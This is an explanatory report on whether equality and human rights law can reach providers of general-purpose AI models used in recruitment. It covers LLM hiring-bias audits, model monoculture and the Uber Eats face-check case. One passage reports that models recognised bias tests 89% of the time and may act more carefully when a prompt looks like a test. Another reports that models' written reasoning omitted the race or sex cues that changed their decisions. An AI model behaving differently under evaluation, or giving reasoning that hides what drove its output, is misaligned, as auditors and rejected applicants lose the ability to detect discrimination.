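# Can equality and human rights enforcement reach general-purpose AI models that others deploy?

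## How a general-purpose model comes to decide about a person, and whom the law holds responsible

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar kind. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls general-purpose models "foundation models" and distinguishes them from task-specific systems, which do one job.

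Equality law, or anti-discrimination law, forbids employers, landlords, service providers and public bodies from treating people worse because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. British lawyers call these traits protected characteristics. Individuals enforce the law by suing, and many countries also have an equality body, a public institution that promotes the law and can act on breaches. In Britain, this is the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

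Legislators wrote equality and human rights duties for organisations that make their own decisions. An employer that screens applicants with a language model still sends the rejections, but another company trained the model and a third may have built the screening product. The same model may also influence decisions at thousands of other organisations. Whether enforcement can reach the company that trained the model is unsettled in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and courts have so far considered the question mostly in disputes over narrower tools.

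### One model, three products, 600 employers

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it. Three software companies each build a recruitment product on that model. The first product has 300 employers as customers, the second 200 and the third 100. A woman who spent six years out of paid work to bring up her children applies to 50 of these 600 employers in one year, and 41 of them reject her before anyone reads her CV.

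Many employers already depend on a few suppliers in this way. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the vendor HireVue in May 2023. They also obtained the records of another vendor, pymetrics, which scored about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They found that more applicants received only rejections than chance would produce. Pymetrics trained its own narrow models on how applicants played online games, so its records are evidence about employers that share a vendor, not vendors that share a language model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that the more components screening systems share, the more often the same people should get the same result. If every company ran the same system with the same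 criteria, an applicant would get interviews everywhere or nowhere. Three different products built on one model would give less uniform results.

### From training to a rejection

The model provider, the first company in the chain, gathers the training data, chooses the model's design and size, and trains it. Training produces weights, the large set of numbers that determines what text the model returns for a given input. If the training texts tend to link unbroken employment with competence, the model can reproduce that link in any task that involves a CV, even though no engineer wrote a rule about career breaks. Whether the link does harm depends on what later companies do with the model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats social bias as relative to context, which means a provider cannot eliminate it while training a model for every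 use at once.

The provider then releases the model in one of two ways. It can sell access through an interface, where the customer's software sends text to the provider's computers and receives text back, and the weights never leave the provider. The provider can swap in a new version, and scores may then shift in products whose makers changed nothing. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with a bank's software and compliance teams, lists such updates among the events that can lead to unfair or erroneous scores. The provider can instead publish the weights for download. A software company can then run the model on its own machines, alter it and keep one version for as long as it likes, but the provider can no longer correct or withdraw the copies.

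A vendor then builds a product for a particular use and sells it to organisations. It directs the model mainly through the prompt, the written instructions that its software sends with each CV and job description. It may also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Punzi and colleagues divide screening into stages. The software extracts facts from the CV, turns the CV and the job description into lists of numbers, scores how well the two match, and ranks the applicants for a shortlist from which a recruiter chooses. A language model can do several of these stages in response to a single prompt.

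In the example, the first vendor asks the model for a score out of 100. The second asks it for strengths and weaknesses and feeds the answers into its own formula. The third fine-tunes the model on its customers' past hiring decisions. A preference for unbroken employment could therefore come from the model itself and affect all three products, from the wording of a prompt and affect one of them, or from past decisions by recruiters who disliked career breaks and affect only the third. Real chains can be longer. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* lists fine-tuners and integrators as separate roles.

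The deployer is the organisation that uses the product on people, here the employer. It writes the job description, sets the score below which an application goes no further, and decides whether a recruiter looks at the rest. Employers using pymetrics had similar discretion. The standard cut-off was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some customers preferred three colours or five bands. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so a recommendation against an applicant came close to a rejection.

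Sources name these links differently. Under the EU AI Act, a company in the vendor's position is the "provider" of an AI system (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the vendor a deployer and the employer a user.

### What each party can find out

| Party | Can examine | Usually cannot examine |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, weights, its own test results | The employer's cut-off, the use of each score, who got the job |
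| Vendor | Its prompts and software, the model's answers to test CVs, scores across its customers | Training data and, with a paid interface, the weights |
| Employer | Its own applicants, their scores, its own hires | The prompts, the model, results at other employers |
| Applicant | Her CV and her rejections | Whether software scored her, her scores, how other applicants fared |

The vendor can find out more than the table may suggest. It can run the same CV through the product with and without the six-year gap and compare the scores. Punzi and colleagues recommend tests of this sort, which remove one attribute of a CV at a time. The tests work even on a model behind a paid interface, but they show only that a feature lowers the score, not why. With downloaded weights, the vendor can also estimate from inside the model how much each feature contributed, although the model's workings remain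 hard to interpret.

An employer can at least count outcomes by group if it knows which group each applicant belongs to, but often it does not. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants for this information, and only about 40% of the applicants in its records had stated their race.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, conclude that nobody in the chain has complete information. They give three reasons why the organisation at the end may be unaware of a risk: companies further up withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality; those companies may not realise they have created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several components interact in use. A bad prompt on a sound model is an easier case than a harmless prompt that happens to bring out a bias no earlier test had found.

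*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the developer of a task-specific tool knows its final use and often works on it with the customer. Pymetrics, for example, trained a model for each role on the game results of at least 50 current staff whom the employer had picked. A general-purpose model provider does not work with the 600 employers in this way.

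### Duties that follow the role

British law prohibits discrimination only in the settings covered by the Equality Act 2010, which the House of Commons Library lists as work, services and public functions, premises, education, clubs and associations, and transport. Within each setting, the duty not to discriminate falls on whoever holds a certain role. An employer owes it to staff and to people seeking work, and according to the Act's official notes it covers the arrangements for filling a job, which would include a screening product. A landlord owes the duty to would-be tenants, and a bank owes it to customers. Public bodies must also have due regard to equality whenever they act, a requirement known as the public sector equality duty. EU and American law also attach their duties mainly to such roles.

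The model provider in the example holds some of them, since it employs staff and supplies a service to the three vendors. It holds none towards the rejected applicant, who never asked it for a job or bought anything from it. The vendors are closer to her, but their customers are employers. American claimants have tried to hold vendors liable by arguing that a vendor is the employer's agent, meaning someone who acts on the employer's behalf and under its control.

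### Direct and indirect discrimination, justification and the burden of proof

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. A landlord who turns away a couple because they are Black discriminates directly. Such discrimination can be hard to recognise in the output of a language model, which may infer sex or ethnic origin from a first name even if nobody mentioned either in the prompt.

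A rule or practice that applies to everyone is unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and lacks a justification. For example, an employer that rejects every CV with a gap of more than two years shuts out more women than men, because more women leave work to care for children. Acas, the British advisory service on workplace disputes, points out that the employer need not have meant any harm.

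The American counterpart is disparate impact, which regulators there screen for with a numerical test. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the test has two conditions. The group's selection rate must be less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group, and the gap must be statistically significant, with a test statistic of at least 1.96. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a hiring screen, the ratio is 0.70 and the statistic is about 2.15, so both conditions hold. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women pass, the ratio is the same but the statistic is about 0.96, so the second condition fails. A small employer could use a biased product for years without enough data to show a significant gap, while its vendor has data from hundreds of employers.

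An employer can defend a claim of indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A hospital might justify a rule against long career gaps when it hires surgeons, who need recent practice, but a warehouse would struggle to justify the same rule for packers. To use this defence, the employer has to be able to name its criterion. If a model marked down the applicant's CV, the criterion may not appear in any document, and the employer would first have to find out what it was. Under the Equality Act, direct discrimination can be justified in this way only when it is based on age.

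According to the official notes on the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must first establish facts that, in the absence of any other explanation, point to a breach. The burden then shifts to the defendant to prove that it did not discriminate. In the notes' example, a man of Chinese ethnic origin is not interviewed for a promotion, but white colleagues with less experience and fewer qualifications are. His employer must then prove that race played no part.

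That man could make comparisons within his own workplace, but the woman with 41 rejections does not know who got the interviews, what their CVs contained or what scores the software gave them. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the law reform organisation JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) about an earlier obstacle: people cannot complain about an AI system if they do not know that anyone used one. Once a claimant gets past the first step, the employer's ignorance of the model counts against the employer, which gives it a reason to demand evidence from its vendor. The shift works only against a defendant who owed a duty, so it puts no direct pressure on the model provider.

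### Why human rights law binds public bodies

Human rights treaties place duties on the states that make them, and Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 follows the same pattern. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) that the Act applies to public bodies and not to private actors, and that the EHRC has stronger powers to enforce the Equality Act. A person can therefore use the Human Rights Act to challenge a police force that scans faces in the street, but not a supermarket that scans them at its door.

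Human rights apply to companies mostly through statutes other than the Human Rights Act. Stephenson gave the examples of the Equality Act, which protects people from discrimination, and data protection law, which protects their privacy. If 40 of the 600 employers are local councils, those 40 owe the applicant duties under the Human Rights Act that the other 560 do not, although all of them use the same model. The model's provider owes her no duties under that Act, whichever employer she applies to.

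A state can also pass on its duties by contract. The barrister Louise Hooper suggested to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that government write human rights requirements into its contracts for AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which Britain had signed but not ratified by February 2026, also works through the state. Stephenson understood the treaty to bring together existing standards without creating new powers for regulators.

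### Where responsibility comes apart

When the applicant suspects that her career break counted against her, the cause may lie in the model's weights, a vendor's prompt or an employer's cut-off. She receives the same rejection in each case, and under British law her claim is against the employer. This makes sense because she knows who the employer is, and the employer chose the product and knows what it wanted from it. Reed and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, while adding duties for others who shape the risk.

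The employer cannot inspect the model, however, and may have had little say over the terms of purchase. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. Hooper had told the Committee that deployers should not carry risks created upstream, which they may not properly understand because nobody has explained them. She added that insurers in the United States were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, so a loss that a developer passes on may fall on an organisation with no cover for it.

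Scale makes the law hard to enforce. A successful claim against one employer changes that employer's practice, but the other 599 can keep using their products. The EHRC could not pursue hundreds of employers one at a time. Its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, and Stephenson described capacity, more than legal power, as its main difficulty. An order that changed the model could reach every product at once, but it would need a legal basis against a company that has no relationship with the applicant, and proof that the fault lay in the model and not in something a vendor had added. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) identified the scale and wide range of uses of AI systems as obstacles to attributing legal liability.

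Providers can argue that they should not be liable for uses they could not foresee. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes many uses of a general-purpose model as hard or impossible to foresee, and connects this to a general reluctance to hold its makers liable for what happens downstream. The argument is weaker for recruitment, since a company that sells model access to the makers of hiring software can easily learn what they use it for. But the company cannot establish on its own whether a lower score for a career break is justified, because that depends on the job and the employer's reasons.

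## What hiring experiments show about bias carried from one model to many users

The example of the 600 employers assumes that a preference inside one language model can reach every product built on it. Researchers can test much of this directly by having a model judge the same CV repeatedly with one detail changed. The method comes from economists, who send real employers pairs of applications that differ only in a name associated with one sex or ethnic group, then count the replies. In the largest field experiment of this kind, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Companies differed widely, and according to *Picking on the Same Person*, 21% of them accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who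 met bias at one company could therefore hope to avoid it at the next, but this may be less likely if employers share a model.

### The same CV under different names

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the experiment on fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built pairs of candidates with the same education, employment history, age and sex, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and say yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs against real job adverts, and only pairs with different answers show bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is 2.12 percentage points, about the same as in the field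 experiment.

Nine of the thirteen later models reversed the racial gap, favouring Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men by 1.9 points, but ten of the twelve later models tested on sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Such gaps can be unlawful in either direction, since equality law generally protects men and white people on the same terms as women and Black people. A provider's update could therefore change which group an employer's software disadvantages.

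A model that shows little bias in a simple test may show more in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 information technology CVs and told them not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps in invitation rates by race and gender were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer's software might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the text for Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each invited Black candidates at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white candidates. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

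The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the written reasoning, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity. An employer that kept such explanations as its record of why it rejected people would find no sign of the bias in them.

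### Why the studies disagree

Audits from 2024 had already produced conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can match CVs to jobs. These models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, according to a review of earlier work in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Gaebler and colleagues had language models assess applicants for teaching posts and found moderate differences favouring women and minorities. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that some of this conflict comes from the age of the models, but the choice of measure also matters.

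Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. All five models, in both roles, gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, and in the audit by Gao and colleagues a DeepSeek model had selected women for interview at a rate 2.1 percentage points higher than men. A product could therefore pass a test for bias against women in shortlisting and still suggest lower pay for them.

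The result also depends on how a CV signals identity. In this experiment, the female versions included words such as "empathetic" and the male versions words such as "decisive", because real CVs and references often differ in that way. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptive words in both versions of 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns alone raised the male salary in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior one. Where this effect was detectable, it made up a third to three fifths of the total gap. The wording of the CV produced the rest, which a test that changes only the name would not detect.

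Some newer models show almost no bias when the prompt is plain. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They compared groups in 36 ways and found no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. The shortlisting gap by race was 0.2 points, well within chance. The order of the candidates in the prompt mattered at least as much as their names, with those listed first ranking about a tenth of a place higher. When asked the purpose of an obvious test with identical CVs, the models identified it as a test of bias 89% of the time. If models behave more carefully when a prompt looks like a test, an audit may understate the bias in actual use.

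The two sets of results are compatible. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without company details, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias under that condition. The null result is good evidence of how the five models rate short profiles with different names, but it is little evidence of how the same models behave in a recruitment product that adds a long prompt and an employer's own text.

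### Bias from the model and bias added later

To hold a model provider responsible, a claimant would need evidence that the bias came from the model. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that test models without involving a vendor or employer. Providers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then use post-training on selected examples and feedback to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open-weight models from ten providers on the same prompts. They gave each model a vacancy and two candidates and asked which one to call back, across 76 occupations and 121,600 times per model. Names signalled race and sex, and graduation years signalled age.

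Post-training lowered the callback rate of candidates over 45, relative to those under 35, by 3.6 points on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The shifts on race and sex were smaller and came mainly from a few models. For the Olmo models, the researchers could test versions from partway through post-training, and traced the age bias to the stage at which a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's choice of candidates by skills and experience more than any other, so a provider could not simply drop it. A vendor that buys access to the finished model has no say in how it was trained.

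Employers can add bias through the wording of a job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates when a posting used inclusive language and put them at a disadvantage when it used phrases about cultural fit. However, another model might have reacted differently to the same words.

An investigator could separate the causes by changing one component at a time. In the 600-employer example, she would send the same matched CVs through all three products, then through the model without any vendor's prompt, and then through each vendor's prompt with a different model. A gap that appears with the original model under every prompt points to the provider. If the gap appears with one vendor's prompt whatever the model, the vendor is the likelier source. A gap that appears only with one employer's advert points to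 that employer.

Some gaps will be harder to attribute to one party. In the experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the models appeared unbiased without the company's text, and the text contained no instruction to prefer anyone. The gap came from the combination, so neither party would have found it by testing its own part.

Their remedy located the patterns in a model's internal calculations that track race and sex, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint each time the model ran. In the four open-weight models they treated, this cut the gaps to under 2.5 points and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A vendor that uses a model through a paid interface cannot make this change, but the model's provider can. This is an argument for placing some duty on the provider, even when the employer's text brought out the bias.

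### When every employer rejects the same person

A biased model does more harm if applicants cannot avoid it by applying elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that could each use their own ranking of candidates or a common algorithm. They showed that sharing an algorithm carries risks even without unexpected events, and noted the concern that an applicant it ranks low might be rejected everywhere.

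*Picking on the Same Person* measures this concern as the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects, divided by the share expected by chance. If two employers each reject half of their applicants independently, a quarter should get two rejections. If 40% do, the measure is 1.6. In tests on three standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. Outcomes were more alike when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. This suggests that, in the running example, the vendor that fine-tunes will differ most from the other two. The experiments used models much smaller than today's and did not cover prompting.

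Employers that choose different models can still reject the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had made them. Twenty models then rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In a simulation, 20 firms each picked one of these models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had decided independently, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%.

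Bone and colleagues found the same pattern in their ten models and identified which candidates it affected. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. Base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and post-trained models excluded 17.3%. Ten models that each independently turned down half the candidates would have excluded about 1%. Most of the rise came from better agreement about skills and experience, which is what employers want. But the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger candidates with otherwise matching profiles.

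Models from ten companies produced a similar pattern, so the fact that all three recruitment products disadvantage older applicants is weaker evidence that the model they share is to blame. A claimant would also need the component-by-component test.

Records from real hiring show a milder effect. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of applicants who sought ten positions through pymetrics were rejected for all ten. In their simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, replies in the field experiment by Kline and his co-authors almost exactly matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. In a sample of 939 pymetrics applicants, even the least successful passed 52 of 495 models. These were narrow models, but pymetrics reused an applicant's game results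 for 330 days, much as an applicant reuses a CV. Products built on one language model might agree with each other more than these models did, or less, and these studies contain no comparable records for them.

Some researchers doubt that shared models are so harmful. Firms must still fill their vacancies, so when they all want the same people, they move down their lists once their favourites accept other offers. Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When every firm used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they preferred more, because several firms competed for them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applicants with time to send many applications. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) likewise focuses on who ends up with a job, and warns that ending reliance on one model may only shift the exclusion to other people.

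The point is a good reply to the claim that shared models put more people out of work, but it does not answer a discrimination claim, which depends on who misses out. If the people at the bottom of every list are disproportionately old, firms will reach them last, however many vacancies they eventually fill.

### Six hundred small gaps

Most of the gaps in these experiments are a few points wide, and a single employer would struggle to detect them. Suppose each of the 600 employers receives applications from 100 men and 100 women and shortlists 30 men and 27 women. That 3-point gap matches the widest racial gap Gao and colleagues measured.

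The American four-fifths rule comes from Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines in the 2024 Code of Federal Regulations. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 27 divided by 30, or 0.9, so all 600 employers pass.

The statistical test asks whether chance could explain the gap. It divides the gap by the size of gap that luck would typically produce if the software treated both groups alike. For one employer, the overall shortlisting rate is 28.5%, and the calculation is

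z = (0.30 − 0.27) / √(0.285 × 0.715 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.47.

Chance would typically produce a gap of 6.4 points between two groups of this size, so a gap of 3 points is not evidence of a real difference. The test statistic z, which is the observed gap divided by the typical chance gap, would reach the threshold of 1.96 by chance in only about one test in twenty. Pooling the records leaves the gap at 3 points but shrinks the gap that chance would typically produce.

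| Records in the test | Men and women, each | Shortlisted men / women | Typical gap from luck, in points | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 100 | 30 / 27 | 6.4 | 0.47 |
| 18 employers | 1,800 | 540 / 486 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| Third vendor, 100 employers | 10,000 | 3,000 / 2,700 | 0.64 | 4.7 |
| Second vendor, 200 employers | 20,000 | 6,000 / 5,400 | 0.45 | 6.6 |
| First vendor, 300 employers | 30,000 | 9,000 / 8,100 | 0.37 | 8.1 |
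| All 600 employers | 60,000 | 18,000 / 16,200 | 0.26 | 11.5 |

Data from eighteen employers would be enough to reveal the gap, and each vendor could find it in its own records. This makes vendors' records useful in claims against them, such as the American one against Workday, in a way that no single employer's records are.

The pooled figures still pass the four-fifths rule, because pooling leaves the ratio at 0.9. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and a claimant could point to 1,800 lost places on shortlists. Evidence from elsewhere can be considered when an employer's own figures indicate adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, and when others used the procedure in the same manner. But a ratio of 0.9 hardly indicates adverse impact under the rule, and three products with different prompts may not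 count as one procedure. The guidelines don't cover age, although it produced the most consistent bias in the study by Bone and colleagues. Britain's Equality Act sets no fixed ratio.

The American rule may not last, though the arithmetic does not depend on its threshold. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, was unconstitutional, and it specifically named the guidelines. Employers can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII and state law, as HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its interpretation from January 2027, though the National Law Review reported that this would not bind other agencies.

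The most doubtful assumption in that calculation is that the 120,000 applications came from 120,000 different people. The woman with the career break, for example, appears in the records 50 times. Suppose 2,400 people sent 50 applications each, and the shared model gave each person the same result everywhere. The records would then contain only 2,400 independent results, and z would fall from 11.5 to about 1.6, below the usual threshold for significance. If the correlation between one person's results were only 0.2, z would be about 3.5. Extra applications from the same person add less evidence when the model's decisions are more consistent.

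An investigator can correct for this by treating each applicant, not each application, as the unit of the test. Gao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole job adverts instead of single pairs. The correction requires recognising the same person across employers. Pymetrics could do this because it gave each applicant a single identifier, but three vendors with separate records would have to share personal data to do it.

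Pooling results across jobs can also hide discrimination in some of them. Across all pymetrics applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, just as in the example. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Neither calculation shows why a gap exists, since the groups applying for real jobs may differ in ways that matter for the work. Tests with matched CVs rule out such differences, but only for the prompts and adverts that the investigator has reproduced.

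## Uber Eats and Microsoft's face check: a British claim against the deployer

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire, sued under the Equality Act 2010, alleging that Uber's face check, which ran on Microsoft software, was racially discriminatory. His evidence was two messages in which Uber Eats gave different reasons for ending his access to the platform, and he had no matched tests or pooled records. The case settled before a full hearing, which left undecided whether a supplier like Microsoft could be liable. The answer depends on the wording of the Act and on a few cases about other disputes.

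### The lockout and the claim

Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019, when, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the app did not regularly ask him for selfies. In 2020 Uber introduced a check that compared a courier's new selfie with his profile photo. A courier who could not get into the app could not work.

According to Manjang, as recorded in the Employment Tribunal's *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), he received an email at 9.13 pm on 30 April 2021 saying that Uber had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. At 11.56 pm he received a message saying that he had failed the face check. He replied that the algorithm appeared to be racist and that the app made him take photos several times a day, and he asked for a person to look at the pictures. The next day Uber confirmed its decision, citing "continued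 mismatches".

Manjang sued in the autumn of 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (treating someone badly because they complained of discrimination). He argued that the face check, and Uber's practice of suspending couriers without having a person compare the photos, disadvantaged Black people because the software failed to match their faces more often.

He sued three Uber companies. Microsoft was not a defendant when the tribunal first considered the case in 2022, or again in 2023. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported him, asked Microsoft in 2021 to suspend Uber's use of the software, according to Biometric Update. The ADCU also lists a letter it received from Microsoft's UK chief executive about limitations on that use. A supplier may be able to stop a harmful use of its product even if it owes the worker no legal duty.

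### Uber's explanation

Uber argued in its defence that the software had never rejected Manjang. Couriers could choose a computer comparison or a human one, and a selfie that failed the computer's comparison went to three human reviewers. Uber's records showed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. Manjang passed all 36 checks for which he chose the computer and failed one of the seven for which he chose people, on 1 December 2020. Uber later recovered the photo from the failed check, which was dark, and concluded that it probably did show him.

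The Employment Tribunal's *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) records that the suspension came from a separate rule, which Uber called McFly and disclosed only after the first hearing. The rule removed any courier who had one failed check on file and four login attempts whose time, place and change of device suggested that several people were sharing the account. Uber blamed human error for the messages about mismatched photos. It had restored Manjang's account in September 2021 without messaging him, and looked into the case more closely after the press reported that he intended to sue.

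If this account was right, human reviewers misjudged a dark photo, and Uber counted their mistake against Manjang five months later under its own rule. In that case, a claim against Microsoft would have failed on the facts. Manjang disputed the account, saying the records omitted selfies that the app had rejected, which an Uber witness described as photos the system could not check at all. He also amended his claim to argue, in the alternative, that the human checks were discriminatory.

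The amendment shows an advantage of suing the deployer. Manjang could challenge Uber's whole process without knowing which part had failed him, but a claim against the supplier of one part would have depended on that part being at fault.

### Two refusals to end the case early

In November 2021 Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, or to make Manjang pay a £1,000 deposit to continue. A tribunal can strike out a claim on its merits only if the claim has no reasonable prospect of success. In July 2022 the judge refused both requests, describing Uber's check records as "only one piece of the puzzle". Uber had produced no documents about the suspicious logins and no written procedures. Both sides accepted that Uber had not given Manjang the correct reasons at the time.

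Uber appealed, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal paused the appeals so that Uber could ask the same judge to reconsider. After a hearing in September 2023, the judge again let the case go ahead, removing only an allegation about Uber's conduct in the litigation. By then Uber had explained the McFly rule. The judge described the suspension as automated but found it still unclear how far face checks, by people or computers, had contributed to it.

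Neither ruling established that the software was biased. Manjang gained time to get information from Uber, and his argument improved as Uber disclosed more. Uber could explain the login rule because the rule was its own. An employer that screens CVs with a language model could not disclose the model's training data, because it does not have them. An employment tribunal can order people outside the case to disclose documents, but only if they are in Great Britain, so this power is of limited use against a foreign model provider.

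### The settlement and the questions it left open

The parties settled in March 2024, before a 17-day full hearing that the tribunal had scheduled for November. The EHRC announced the financial settlement in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* and said that it and the ADCU had funded the case. Yara Ali-Adib, an EHRC solicitor, noted in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* (2025) that Uber admitted no liability.

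The law firm BCLP (2024) pointed out that no tribunal would now test whether the software was racially biased. Two years later the EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, nevertheless told Parliament that the technology had not recognised Manjang and was worse at recognising Black faces. Manjang had alleged both, but Uber disputed that the software had failed to recognise him.

The tribunal never decided whether the Act's employment rules applied to the courier. They cover anyone with "a contract personally to do work", not only ordinary employees, but Uber let couriers register substitutes, which could have counted against him. The tribunal also never decided whether Uber could justify the check. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes the check as a response to British licensing requirements, and meeting those would probably have been a legitimate aim. The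 dispute would then have been about proportionality, including how often the check wrongly rejected people of different races and how easily they could get mistakes corrected.

An expert could have measured those errors, because a selfie either shows the account holder or does not. When a language model gives a CV 62 out of 100, there is no correct score to compare it with. A claimant would have to compare selection rates or test matched CVs, so the evidence in a case like Manjang's would be harder to gather against a general-purpose model. The supply chain was also shorter than many, since Uber itself ran the check that used Microsoft's technology. In the example of the 600 employers, a vendor stands between the model provider and the employer that makes the decision.

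### Who owes the main duties

Manjang's main claim was indirect discrimination under section 19 of the Equality Act, which covers a person who "applies to B a provision, criterion or practice" that is discriminatory. Uber applied the face check to its couriers. A vendor that only gives an employer a score can argue that the employer applied the criterion, though this is less convincing if the vendor's software sends out rejections automatically. A model provider is further removed, since its model returns text to a vendor and has no rule about whom to hire.

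Applying such a criterion is unlawful only if the person who applies it also owes one of the Act's duties. Section 39 places a duty on the employer (A) that covers "the arrangements A makes for deciding to whom to offer employment", and neither the vendor nor the model provider is offering the job. Section 41 protects people whom one company employs and supplies to another, such as agency staff. Its duty falls on whoever "makes work available", so it could apply to a warehouse that uses agency workers, but not to the maker of the software that ranks them.

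Section 29 covers anyone "concerned with the provision of a service to the public", and protects "a person requiring the service". A bank's customer is such a person, but the vendor serves only the bank. The position changes if the vendor deals with the public directly. For instance, the applicants who played pymetrics' games could argue that they had used the vendor's own service. A model provider that runs a public chatbot owes this duty to the chatbot's users, but that does not help someone whom an employer has rejected using the same model.

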